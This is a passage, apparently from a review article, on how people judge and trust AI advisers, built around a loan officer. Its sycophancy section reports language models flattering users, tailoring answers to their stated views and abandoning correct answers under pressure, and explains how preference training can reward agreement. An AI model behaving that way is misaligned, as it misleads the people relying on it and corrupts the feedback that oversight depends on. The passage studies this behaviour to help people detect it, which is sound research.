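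But participants rated their trust only once, after the last image. By then, those who saw an error at the start had since seen 13 correct classifications, while those who saw one at the end had seen none. Some changed their minds in that time, including one participant who went from thinking it a "bad AI tool" to a "surprisingly really good" one. The result therefore fits the finding by Kahr and colleagues that trust falls after an error at any point and then recovers. The direct effect of timing was also small. Averaged over mild and severe errors, trust was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last, and Freel and colleagues list no significant pairwise difference between early and late errors of equal severity.

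In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues asked 577 people to make diagrams with a generative AI that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. Seeing more errors made people use it less, but this result can't show whether the same errors would reduce use more if they came early. Timing may also have a different effect with a chatbot that argues, like the one Jones and colleagues tested, because someone it has persuaded of a wrong answer may not notice an early error.

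### Second chances over several days

In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) followed people over three sessions, held two days apart. In each session, participants searched twice for the one house out of 12 that met a list of requirements. They could ask a program for a suggestion and check it against the list. The two suggestions in a session were either both right or both wrong, which gave eight possible patterns over the three sessions. About 25 of the 201 people who finished saw each pattern.

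Trust recovered after a bad start. When advice was wrong in the first session and right in the next two, trust rose after the second session and again after the third. People's behavior recovered even after two bad sessions. In the third session, people who had previously received only wrong advice accepted the suggestions they asked for 67% of the time in the first search and 73% in the second, compared with 84% and 89% for people who had never received wrong advice. These percentages come from groups of fewer than 20 people and exclude anyone who didn't ask for a suggestion.

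The evidence for a special effect of the first session is weaker. Among people who received right advice in only one session, average trust over the three sessions was higher if that session came first than if it came last (p = 0.013). Among those who received right advice in two sessions, it made no significant difference which session was the bad one. As in the insect study, people who weighted the sessions equally would also produce the significant result, because a running score averages 61% over the three ratings if the only good session comes first and 11% if it comes last. The gap in the running score is equally large if the only bad session comes last rather than first (89% against 39%). With groups this small, chance might explain why only one of these differences was significant.

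### Trust as a hidden state

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, describe trust as a state that nobody can observe directly but that researchers can infer from a person's decisions. They use a hidden Markov model, in which a person is always in one of a few hidden states, here low, medium or high trust. The model has three parts:

- **A starting state.** The chance of beginning in each state depends on the person and the first case.
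- **Movement between states.** From one case to the next, trust can rise, fall or stay put. The chances depend on the current state, the new case and whether the person's last decision to accept or reject the AI's advice turned out to be right.
- **A decision.** The person accepts or rejects the advice, with a probability that depends on their trust, the case and the latest feedback.

A model's description can influence how people judge it before they have seen any of its answers. *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025), a study of a job interview training system, found that people agreed more with a model's output when they had read that the model was advanced.

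To test their model, Li and colleagues had 245 people predict whether others earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of 20 cases. Participants learned after each case whether they had been right. The hidden-state model predicted their individual decisions better than several alternatives, including one in which people weigh pros and cons based on the AI's past accuracy.

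The researchers did not vary the order of errors, but the structure of their model has a consequence for first impressions. Past cases can affect future trust only through the person's present state and latest feedback. A simplified version with two states shows what follows. Let *d* be the chance that a person with high trust drops to low trust by the next case, and *r* the chance that a person with low trust rises to high. If the probability of high trust is now p, then at the next case it is

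p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r = r + (1 − d − r)p.

Suppose one loan officer starts with high trust and another with low trust, and both have the same *d* and *r*. The gap between their probabilities of high trust starts at 100 percentage points and is multiplied by 1 − *d* − *r* with every case. If *d* is 10% and *r* is 20%, the gap falls to 17 points after five cases and 3 after ten. If *d* is 2% and *r* is 3%, it is still 60 points after ten cases and takes about 50 to fall to 8. First impressions fade in both examples, but faster when people change their minds more readily. In the income experiment, people's trust was somewhat more stable when mistakes cost them more, which suggests that first impressions would last longer when the stakes are higher.

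A model like this generally gives recent cases more influence than early ones, so it doesn't easily explain the insect experts' reactions. Those who saw the wrong names first ended with 19 correct ones. If they recognized those names as correct, then under this model they should have ended up trusting the classifier more than the other experts did, but their comments suggest that many did not. Perhaps early distrust made them discount the later successes, or perhaps their chance of moving from low to high trust was close to zero.

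Recovery depends on *r*, which depends on what people learn after they stop trusting the model. Li and colleagues estimate that people with low trust who rejected the AI's advice were about 12 percentage points less likely to remain at low trust if the advice turned out to be right than if it turned out to be wrong. But people have to find out that the advice they rejected was good. In the house-search experiment, participants who received wrong advice in every session asked for advice less over time, from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last. If the program had improved after that, most of them would not have found out.

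A loan officer who distrusts the model after a bad start gets only part of this feedback, because she sees whether the applicants she approves repay their loans but not whether the ones she rejects would have.

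## Does agreement on cases you are sure of tell you about the cases you are not?

A loan officer can best judge a model on the applications she feels sure about, but she needs its help most on the doubtful ones, where her own answers are too unreliable to test it. If she trusts the model on the doubtful applications because it agreed with her on the others, she is assuming that a model that is good at one kind of case is also good at the other. Participants in Lu and Yin's Experiment 1 also had to decide whether to extend their trust from high-confidence cases to low-confidence ones.

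### Two models that look alike in a trial

Suppose the officer is right on 90% of the applications she is sure about and 60% of the rest. She tries two models, one steady and one uneven. If each model's errors are independent of hers within each kind of case, the formula for agreement gives these results:

| | Steady model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on her sure cases | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement with her on sure cases | 86% | 86% |
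| Accuracy on her unsure cases | 95% | 55% |
| Agreement with her on unsure cases | 59% | 51% |

She can't tell the two models apart using cases she is sure of, however many she collects. She could do it using cases she is unsure of, but she would need about 600 of them from each model, whereas someone who learned the outcomes would need about 17. After an ordinary trial she would probably think equally well of both models. If she then adopted one model's answers on her unsure cases, her accuracy on them would rise from 60% to 95% with the steady model and fall to 55% with the uneven one.

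Practice cases were a similarly poor guide in an experiment by Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), reported in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. Participants looked for animals in wildlife camera photographs. They first practiced on 10 images with help from a model, which was right on nine. The next 80 images all came from the small fraction that the system would normally pass to a person because the model was unreliable on them. The researchers chose these images so that the model was right on half. Participants did better when they were told that the model had deferred to them but were not shown its prediction. This fits the idea that they gave the predictions too much weight, although the researchers did not test whether the model's good practice record was the reason.

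People also accept answers they cannot check. Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, showed people a program's answers to factual questions, along with a passage that left out a fact they needed to verify the answer. Participants agreed with 61% of the wrong answers, compared with 47% among those who also saw the missing fact. An officer who starts following the uneven model on doubtful applications may therefore keep doing so for some time.

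### Why success on easy cases seems to promise more

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe a way of thinking that would justify the officer's step. It assumes that every solver has a single level of ability and every task has a single level of difficulty. More ability raises the chance of success on any task, and more difficulty lowers it for any solver. Designers of school tests use similar assumptions to grade students. Under these assumptions, a solver who does better than another on easy tasks will do at least as well on hard ones. So if the officer thinks the model is at least as good as she is on her sure cases, she can expect it to be at least as good on the rest. The uneven model breaks this rule, because it beats her by five points on the sure cases and trails her by five on the others.

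People can go wrong with a machine by assuming that it struggles with the same tasks as they do. Dreyfuss and Raux call this *human projection* and write it as

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI,

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection).

A small example shows what someone who projects completely would learn from a single answer. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one gets 98% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones right, and a weak one gets 80% and 20%. Bayes' rule then gives:

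| What the person sees | Chance that the assistant is strong | Expected accuracy on another hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 45% |
| Right on an easy case | 55% | 48% |
| Right on a hard case | 78% | 59% |
| Wrong on an easy case | 9% | 25% |
| Wrong on a hard case | 27% | 34% |

A right answer on an easy case is weak evidence that an assistant is good, since poor assistants usually get easy cases right too, but a wrong answer nearly halves the person's expectations of the assistant. If the assistant's accuracy were unrelated to how difficult people find a case, a mistake on an easy case would be no worse a sign than a mistake on a hard one.

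### What people infer from a model's answers

To see whether people think this way, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests to online participants and to ChatGPT 3.5. The participants got 67% right and ChatGPT 82%. The researchers measured how hard each problem was for humans by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

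Another 911 people estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving particular problems, with a bonus for accuracy. Their estimates averaged about 90% for the problems that people found easiest and 65% for the hardest. They therefore expected too much of ChatGPT on easy problems and too little on hard ones. When 222 other people made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person, the averages were about 85% for the easiest problems and 30% for the hardest. So people expected ChatGPT to struggle more on problems that humans find harder, but to struggle less than humans do.

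The researchers also showed participants how ChatGPT had done on one problem and asked them to revise their estimate for a second problem, which was always hard. Based on the regression results, a success on a typical hard problem raised the estimate about 13 points more than a success on a typical easy one. A failure on a typical easy problem lowered it about 5 points more than a failure on a typical hard one. Both differences fit the pattern in the table above, but the first problem's difficulty affected estimates more when ChatGPT succeeded than when it failed.

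*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) covered many more subjects. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 test sets, which ranged from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They see some subjects as related and others as separate, so a good answer about a television comedy doesn't raise their expectations of a model's arithmetic.

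Vafa and colleagues trained a program on these judgments to predict when people would change their minds. For random pairs of questions, it predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. It predicted that a right answer to a basic question about color would hardly affect people's opinion of the model's ability in chemistry, but that a wrong one might.

This kind of inference can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees that the first model can do only arithmetic will use it only for that and get no wrong answers. If she concludes that the second model can also do single-variable calculus and uses it equally for all three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong.

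The researchers looked for this problem in eight real models by comparing the models' answers with what their program predicted people would expect. GPT-4 matched expectations best for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more than 50% likely to be right. It matched them worst for users who demanded 99%, although the eight scores were very close, ranging from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best model. This ranking is less secure than the findings about how people revise their estimates, because the models are from 2023 or earlier and the expectations are a program's predictions.

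Experience with both kinds of task does not always correct the error. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants assign 60 math problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI. Colored labels separated the problems into two types. People solved 78% of the easy type and 23% of the hard type, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants learned after each problem whether their choice had succeeded, and at the end they chose who should do 10 more problems of each type.

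The best plan was to give the AI only the hard tasks. When the researchers presented the AI as humanlike, with a name and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, 55% of participants chose this plan and 34% gave the AI everything. When they presented it as a "black box", 73% chose the best plan and 15% gave it everything. The people who gave the AI everything seem to have assumed, like the officer, that whoever is better at one kind of task is better at both, though they reasoned from hard tasks to easy ones and the officer did the reverse. The researchers had picked the success rates to make this mistake likely, so the 34% doesn't show how common it is elsewhere.

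### Do models find hard what people find hard?

The officer's inference is safer if the cases that are hard for people are also hard for models. In 2023, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues wrote in *On the Perception of Difficulty* that researchers had not yet adequately examined how difficulty differs between people and AI. There is now more evidence, mostly from exam questions. These studies measure difficulty by how many people fail a question or expect to fail it, which is related to, but not the same as, how sure a particular person feels.

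*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. The models were generally less accurate on questions that people expected to be harder, so people's sense of difficulty was a useful guide. But on most tasks, the models made errors on even the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. Science was an exception, with GPT-4 almost perfect up to medium difficulty. The study excluded models that use outside tools or elaborate reasoning techniques. Zhou and colleagues later listed dozens of similar failures in newer systems, including OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, but these anecdotes don't show how often such failures occur.

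Models from 2026 do far better, but their remaining mistakes still follow a different pattern from people's. Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, compared models with students on 7,485 questions. For questions without images, the correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was 0.32 on the first exam and 0.33 on the second. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and 1 would mean the same order of difficulty. The table shows the share of right answers on the second exam.

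| Questions without images | Students | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,244 questions | 75% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| 197 that at most 30% of students got right | 19% | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| 323 that at least two leading models missed | 63% | 89% | 83% | 80% |

The models' scores in the bottom row are low partly because the researchers chose those questions based on the models' mistakes. The students' 63% is more informative because it means most of the questions that were hard for the models were not especially hard for people. Only 40 questions are in both of the smaller groups. Still, on each exam, a question that was hard for students was two to three times as likely as an average question to be hard for the models.

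Images lowered some models' scores more than they lowered students' scores. On the first exam, students scored 71% on questions without images and 64% on questions with them. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 99% to 83%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from over 99% to 97%. A student who tried both models on questions without images would have seen almost no difference between them, and she would not have found the questions with images much harder herself.

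Near-perfect scores can make such correlations look weaker than they are, because the models make too few mistakes to reveal much of a pattern. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models, in 12 configurations, on 828 questions from Spanish exams for entry to specialty training. To allow for this effect, they simulated what would happen if models and candidates found the same questions hard and the models were simply better at all of them. Even with most scores near the maximum, the simulated correlation in difficulty was about 0.63, while the real one was 0.40. The simulation also predicted about 51 questions that every configuration would get right and most candidates would get wrong, but there were 147.

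But the Spanish results also partly support the officer's inference. The models were right every time on the tenth of questions that candidates found easiest, and 72% of the time on the hardest tenth. Someone who expected the same accuracy on the hardest questions as on the easiest would have overestimated the models by 28 percentage points, but would still usually have been right to take their advice. On questions where the candidates' most popular answer was wrong, candidates were right 24% of the time and the models 80%. When the models erred, they chose the candidates' most popular wrong answer about 64% of the time, so they would often have agreed with a person who had made the common mistake.

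On these exams, the models resembled the steady model more than the uneven one, at least for questions without images. That may not hold for a lending model, or for tasks less like the material that language models learn from. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2026) compares how people and language models inflect invented words in four languages. The models tended to make the same kinds of mistakes as people, such as overusing irregular plurals in English. But their accuracy depended more on how many people speak a language than on how complex its grammar is. A speaker judging how hard a word is has no sense of how the number of speakers affects the model's accuracy.

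### Rejecting a model after one obvious mistake

If the officer refused to trust a model with hard applications after it got an easy one wrong, she would reject almost every model. Both models in the opening example disagree with her on 14% of her sure cases, so each has about a 95% chance of disagreeing at least once in a trial of 20 such cases. The model is right in about two-thirds of these disagreements. Even if she were right on all 20, a model with 95% accuracy would make at least one mistake in 64% of such trials. Rejecting models for a single disagreement would exclude the steady model, which could help her a great deal, as often as the uneven one.

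Some of the insect experts reacted much like this to a classifier's early errors, as did people who used the anti-human-like machines. Dreyfuss and Raux tested the reaction more directly with Dewey, a chatbot on a website for parents. They collected pairs of real conversations in which users had asked the same question in different words and Dewey had misunderstood both. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless but one as much more reasonable. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat would be a reasonable misunderstanding, but advice on brands of baby food would not.

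About 450 current or expecting parents saw the reasonable errors, and about 450 others saw the unreasonable ones. The unreasonable errors lowered parents' estimates of Dewey's performance 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and lowered their trust 75% more. Given a choice between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles, 49% chose Dewey after reasonable errors and 39% after unreasonable ones. Few parents in either group then used Dewey (3.3% and 1.3%, or roughly 15 people and 6), so the result for actual use is much less certain.

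Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so parents who dismissed it were wrong about this chatbot. The parents had seen only its failures, while someone who had used it for a week could have weighed those against its good answers. Bizarre errors may still be a bad sign in general, but to find out, researchers would have to compare many chatbots and see whether those that make stranger errors also make more errors.

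In the German exams, rejecting a model for missing an easy question would have meant losing good advice on hard ones. A student who caught GPT-5.4 in a mistake on the second exam would probably have done so on a question that most students got right. If she then ignored it on the questions that she and her classmates found hardest, she would have given up advice that was right 96% of the time, where students were right only 19% of the time. The Spanish results suggest that an easy mistake deserves more attention when models rarely make one. No configuration there missed any of the text or image questions in the easiest tenth.

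The same person can overreact to AI's mistakes on easy tasks at one time and to its successes on hard tasks at another. Dreyfuss and Raux consider people who assume that AI finds the same tasks hard as humans do, and work out how they would respond as it improved over the years. These people would adopt AI later than they should and then use it too widely, including for tasks that humans still did better.

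## What if the model was made to agree with its user?

The loan officer's lending model predicts from the application alone, so it cannot match her opinion by copying it. Suppose the bank also gives her a chatbot, and she types, "I'd turn this applicant down. Do you agree?" The chatbot's input now includes her opinion, so if it agrees, the reason may be what she typed rather than anything in the application.

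She still made up her mind before seeing the chatbot's reply, as participants do in most of the experiments on advice. This kept the reply from influencing her answer, but the reply could still depend on what she had decided.

### What a match is worth

Suppose the officer is right on 70% of applications, and the chatbot would be right on 80% if it never saw her answers, with errors independent of hers. On some share of applications, it repeats her answer regardless of who is right.

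| Cases on which it repeats her | Agreement | Chatbot's accuracy | She is right if it agrees | It is right if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 80% | 90% | 63% |
| Half | 81% | 75% | 78% | 63% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 70% | It never disagrees |

From the top row of the table to the bottom, agreement rises and accuracy falls. An officer who judged by agreement would prefer the chatbot in the bottom row. That chatbot is right exactly when she is, so asking it doesn't make her any more likely to be right.

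Disagreement is still as informative, because a chatbot that contradicts her can't be repeating her. This assumes that the chatbot is equally likely to repeat her whether its evidence against her is strong or weak. If it contradicts her only when that evidence is strong, its rare disagreements deserve more attention than the table suggests.

A chatbot can also supply examples and arguments, and these can depend on the user's view too. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, work out what happens when a person states a hypothesis and receives examples chosen to fit it. If she takes them for a fair sample, she grows surer of her hypothesis with each one, even if she reasons perfectly. But her choice of hypothesis depended only on what she had seen before, which they call d₀. If d₁ is the chatbot's example, then on average across many such people

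E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀),

so the exchange leaves the group's belief in any hypothesis h where it was. Individuals become more confident, and the group gets no closer to the truth.

One experiment tested this with a guessing game. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them over three rounds, with a chatbot supplying new sequences. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 will feel confirmed, though the sequence fits both rules. Of the 504 people who gave a final answer, those who saw random even numbers found the rule 29.5% of the time. The rate was 8.4% when the chatbot chose sequences to fit the participant's guess, and 5.9% when OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ran the game without instructions on how to choose them. The uninstructed chatbot also raised people's confidence about as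 much as deliberately sycophantic ones did.

Flattery was probably not the cause. A chatbot told to praise participants, but given no instructions about sequences, did no worse than the uninstructed one (11.8%). A program that just continues the most obvious pattern would mislead people in the same way.

### How approval can reward agreement

*Sycophancy* in a language model means tailoring answers to the user's stated view. Developers can cause it without intending to. In a common training method, people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. A second program, the preference model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the assistant to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. Like the loan officer, a rater may be unable to tell which response is correct. If she picks the one that matches what she already thought, her choice helps teach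 the preference model to reward agreement.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 comparisons of responses that the AI company Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. They had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose. But no feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also helped a response. When the researchers selected responses more strongly for a high score from one of Anthropic's preference models, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

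They also tested five assistants of the time. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2. Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time when users questioned its correct answers.

Later evidence also points to the final stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 versions of openly available models, from raw models that had only learned to predict text to released products. Dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent from the raw models but present in every version with further training. That training includes both imitating example conversations and learning from preferences, so this result alone doesn't show that learning from preferences is the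 cause. OpenAI did link user approval to agreeableness when it withdrew a GPT-4o update it found "overly flattering or agreeable". The company acknowledged that it had optimized for short-term user satisfaction, as Sun and Wang (2025) recount in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*.

### One model, four levels of agreement

A model's accuracy on neutral questions may be a poor guide to its accuracy once a user takes a side. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy above agreement, two sycophantic versions were told to support the user gently or strongly, and the baseline had no such instructions. The table shows how often each version was right on neutral exam questions, how often it ended up right when a simulated user kept arguing for another answer, and how often it told both parties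 to a personal conflict that they were not in the wrong.

| Version | Right on neutral questions | Right after repeated pressure | Sided with both parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | 19% |
| Baseline | 54% | 60% | 25% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% | 41% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% | 63% |

The first two columns come from different sets of questions, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The versions were indistinguishable on neutral questions, but the strongly sycophantic one was almost always wrong under pressure.

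The pressure was heavy, though. In tests where the user suggested a wrong answer only once, or just asked whether the model was sure, the four versions wrongly changed between 3% and 15% of their answers. A user who mentions her view in passing is therefore much less likely to lead the model into a wrong answer than one who argues for it. GPT-5.4-mini is also a small model, and others may behave differently.

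Siding with the user is common across models from different companies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5, between March and August 2025 on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, 51% of the models' answers sided with the poster. The forum's verdicts are opinions, but a model that didn't tend to favor the person asking would probably disagree with those verdicts less often.

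### Do people take agreement for objectivity?

The three experiments on users come from the same project, which Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 with an additional study. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives to GPT-4o and discussed it over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

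Compared with people whose chatbot disapproved, those who talked to the approving version rated its capability and reliability 8% higher and the quality of its responses 9% higher. They were also 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions, and they rated themselves about one point more in the right in the conflict, on a seven-point scale. Participants described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest" about as often as they did the disapproving one.

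In the additional study, some of the 801 participants were told that a reply came from another person, and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the source more when they were told it was a person, but the label made no significant difference to how far the reply swayed their judgment, and distrust of AI in general did not protect them from being swayed.

These comparisons set the approving chatbot against one that condemned the user, with no neutral chatbot between them, so the gap in trust could be due to condemnation lowering trust as much as to agreement raising it. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral version was hard to create because readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. The live study also can't show that people trusted the less accurate chatbot, because nobody knew who had really been at fault.

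Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar pattern with political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in the preprint *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Participants discussed issues such as gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that challenged them or, in the first two experiments, one with no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. People saw the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both kinds to favor a side. We would expect this from naive realism.

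Naveed and Fain included an ordinary chatbot as a baseline, which Cheng and colleagues had not. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should be standard, with one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants gave the objective version an average trust rating of 3.73 out of 5, against 4.26 for the baseline, and found it less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the baseline. So people rated the chatbot lower when it agreed less than usual, but no higher when it agreed more. This may be because the baseline already sided with users' stated views 72–80% of the time in tests where 50% would be neutral.

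The objective version may have lost trust because of its tone. Sun and Wang varied tone and agreement separately in a study of 224 people who chatted with a chatbot about driverless cars. The chatbot either moved toward the participant's opinion or kept a balanced position, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Moving toward the participant's opinion raised trust when the tone was neutral but lowered it when the tone was complimentary, apparently because the combination seemed fake.

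Agreement doesn't always win trust. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a study of 100 people, participants whose model agreed with their false factual beliefs trusted it only 58% of the time, and their stated trust fell by the end of the task, while the other participants' trust rose. Perhaps people catch a false statement of fact more easily than a one-sided opinion.

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. They felt that the less sycophantic one gave them more alternative ideas and helped them improve more, but they did not notice when the more sycophantic one led them to over-rely on it. One participant rated a chatbot as unreliable because it had named a problem that the participant still did not believe was real. The researchers present this as a case of under-reliance, so the participant was apparently using disagreement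 to judge a chatbot that was right.

### Why a source gains by slanting

The incentive to agree with an audience is older than chatbots. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) consider readers who want the truth but are unsure how good a newspaper is. Such readers will reasonably think better of a newspaper whose reports fit what they already believe. A newspaper that wants a reputation for quality therefore has a reason to slant its reports toward those beliefs, which can leave everyone worse off. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* emphasizes that the slant need not come from readers' desire for confirmation or from reporters' politics.

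Suppose a credit consultant is choosing what to report to a loan officer who is 70% sure that an applicant will repay. She thinks he is equally likely to be flawless or to be right 80% of the time, and she assumes he reports honestly. He is in fact right 80% of the time, and his evidence points to default. Combined with her evidence, it makes default 63% likely. The table shows the probability she will afterward assign to his being flawless, which started at 50%. If she learns the outcome, the figure is an average over the two possible outcomes.

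| His report | She never learns the outcome | She learns the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Will repay", as she expects | 53% | 20% |
| "Will default", as his evidence suggests | 44% | 35% |

If she can't verify his predictions, the consultant does better by telling her what she expects. A flawless consultant would predict repayment for 70% of such applicants, and one who is right 80% of the time would predict it for only 62%, so predicting repayment makes him look slightly more like the flawless one. If she can verify his predictions, a single mistake proves that he is not flawless, and he does better by reporting what he found.

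Gentzkow and Shapiro's model likewise predicts less bias when the audience receives independent evidence about what happened. It predicts more bias in stories whose outcome is slow to emerge, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006). Competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias, since one may expose another's distortions.

The loan officer sees outcomes only for the applicants she approves, so the consultant can safely slant toward rejection but risks being caught when he slants toward approval. A chatbot's training can resemble the table's middle column even more closely, because a rater who compares two responses on the spot usually can't check them against a later outcome.

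### When agreement is deserved

An assistant should agree with a user who is right, so high agreement does not prove sycophancy. An officer who asks only about the applications she finds easy should expect any accurate chatbot to agree with her often.

Some researchers account for whether the user is right when they measure sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels each user claim as valid or not before grading the response, so a model isn't penalized for agreeing with a true claim. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls sycophancy "regressive" when a model gives up a right answer under pressure and "progressive" when it gives up a wrong one.

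A model may even have good reason to change its answer because of what the user thinks. Suppose a chatbot alone is right on only 60% of applications. When it and the officer differ, and their errors are independent, she is right 61% of the time. Always deferring to her would raise its accuracy from 60% to her 70%. But she could then learn nothing from its agreement, since it would agree whether she was right or wrong. So even if deferring makes the chatbot more accurate, an officer who wants a second opinion needs the answer it would have given without knowing hers.

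### Asking without giving your answer away

The simplest way for her to get that answer is to not give her own. She attaches the application and asks, "Will this applicant repay?" The chatbot can't repeat a view it hasn't seen, so if its answer matches hers, the match is again the kind of evidence she gets from the lending model. It has the same limits, because she and the chatbot may still share errors.

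Leaving her view out takes some care. Batista and Griffiths cite research showing that people who suspect caffeine is harmful search for "caffeine health risks" and don't recognize that the query is biased. An officer who asks "What are the red flags here?", or who summarizes the application and dwells on the missed payments, has told the chatbot roughly what she thinks. It is safer to attach the whole file, and to start a new conversation in case she gave her opinion in the old one.

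A neutral question gets an independent answer, but it doesn't show how the chatbot will behave when she forgets to be neutral. To test that, she can say in one conversation that she is inclined to approve the applicant and in another, with the same file, that she is inclined to reject them. If the chatbot recommends the same decision both times, its answer doesn't depend on which side she takes, but if it agrees with her both times, it is following her. Batista and Griffiths give an everyday example. If you ask a chatbot whether movies are getting longer, "or is it just me?", and then ask whether they are getting shorter, it is likely to say yes to both.

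Researchers use the same idea. Naveed and Fain's last column comes from 1,591 conflicts, each told twice, once from each party's side. *SWAY* (2026) measures how far a model's answer moves when the wording pushes it one way and then the other. In tests of six models, answers moved more when the wording expressed more certainty, and commands had the strongest effect.

The officer can run this test on old applications without waiting for any loan to be repaid. If the chatbot's answer follows her stated view on 20 of 40 applications, the middle row of the first table roughly describes her case, and she should discount its agreement accordingly. A few reversals on close cases are not worrying, since a sensible adviser with weak evidence would give her opinion some weight. Reversals on clear cases are more worrying, and current models may well produce them. When the user's objection named another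 answer, most of the fully trained models that Yao and colleagues tested changed firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

A chatbot that passes the test may still be wrong. One that recommends rejecting every self-employed applicant would pass, because its recommendation stays the same whichever view the officer gives.

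## What corrects a misjudgment based on agreement?

A loan officer who judges a model by how often it agrees with her does so because she has no record of how often it was right. The obvious remedy is to give her that record. In Experiment 2, Lu and Yin tested whether people still judge a model by agreement once they know its accuracy.

### Telling people the model's score

The experiment had 466 participants and used the same 30 speed dates as Experiment 1. On the 20 early cases, where people tend to feel sure, each participant saw predictions from one of four invented models. The model matched the majority answer on either 50% or 80% of these cases and was right on either 50% or 80% of them. A screen then showed the model's accuracy so far. After that, everyone answered the same 10 low-confidence cases with the same predictions from the model.

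Lu and Yin expected early agreement to keep its influence, but people mostly judged the model by its score. Those whose model had scored 80% relied on it more than those whose model had scored 50% (d = 0.39 for the agreement fraction and 0.32 for the switch fraction). Early agreement had no significant overall effect on either measure.

This doesn't quite prove that a score cancels the effect of agreement. Every participant in Experiment 2 saw a score, so the only comparison is with Experiment 1. The most and least agreeable models differed in agreement by 60 percentage points in Experiment 1 but only 30 in Experiment 2, and a 30-point gap made no reliable difference in Experiment 1 either. If half the gap has half the effect on switching, Experiment 2 had about a 75% chance of detecting it. Experiment 2 may have missed an effect, but that would not explain why the trend was reversed among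 people with an accurate model.

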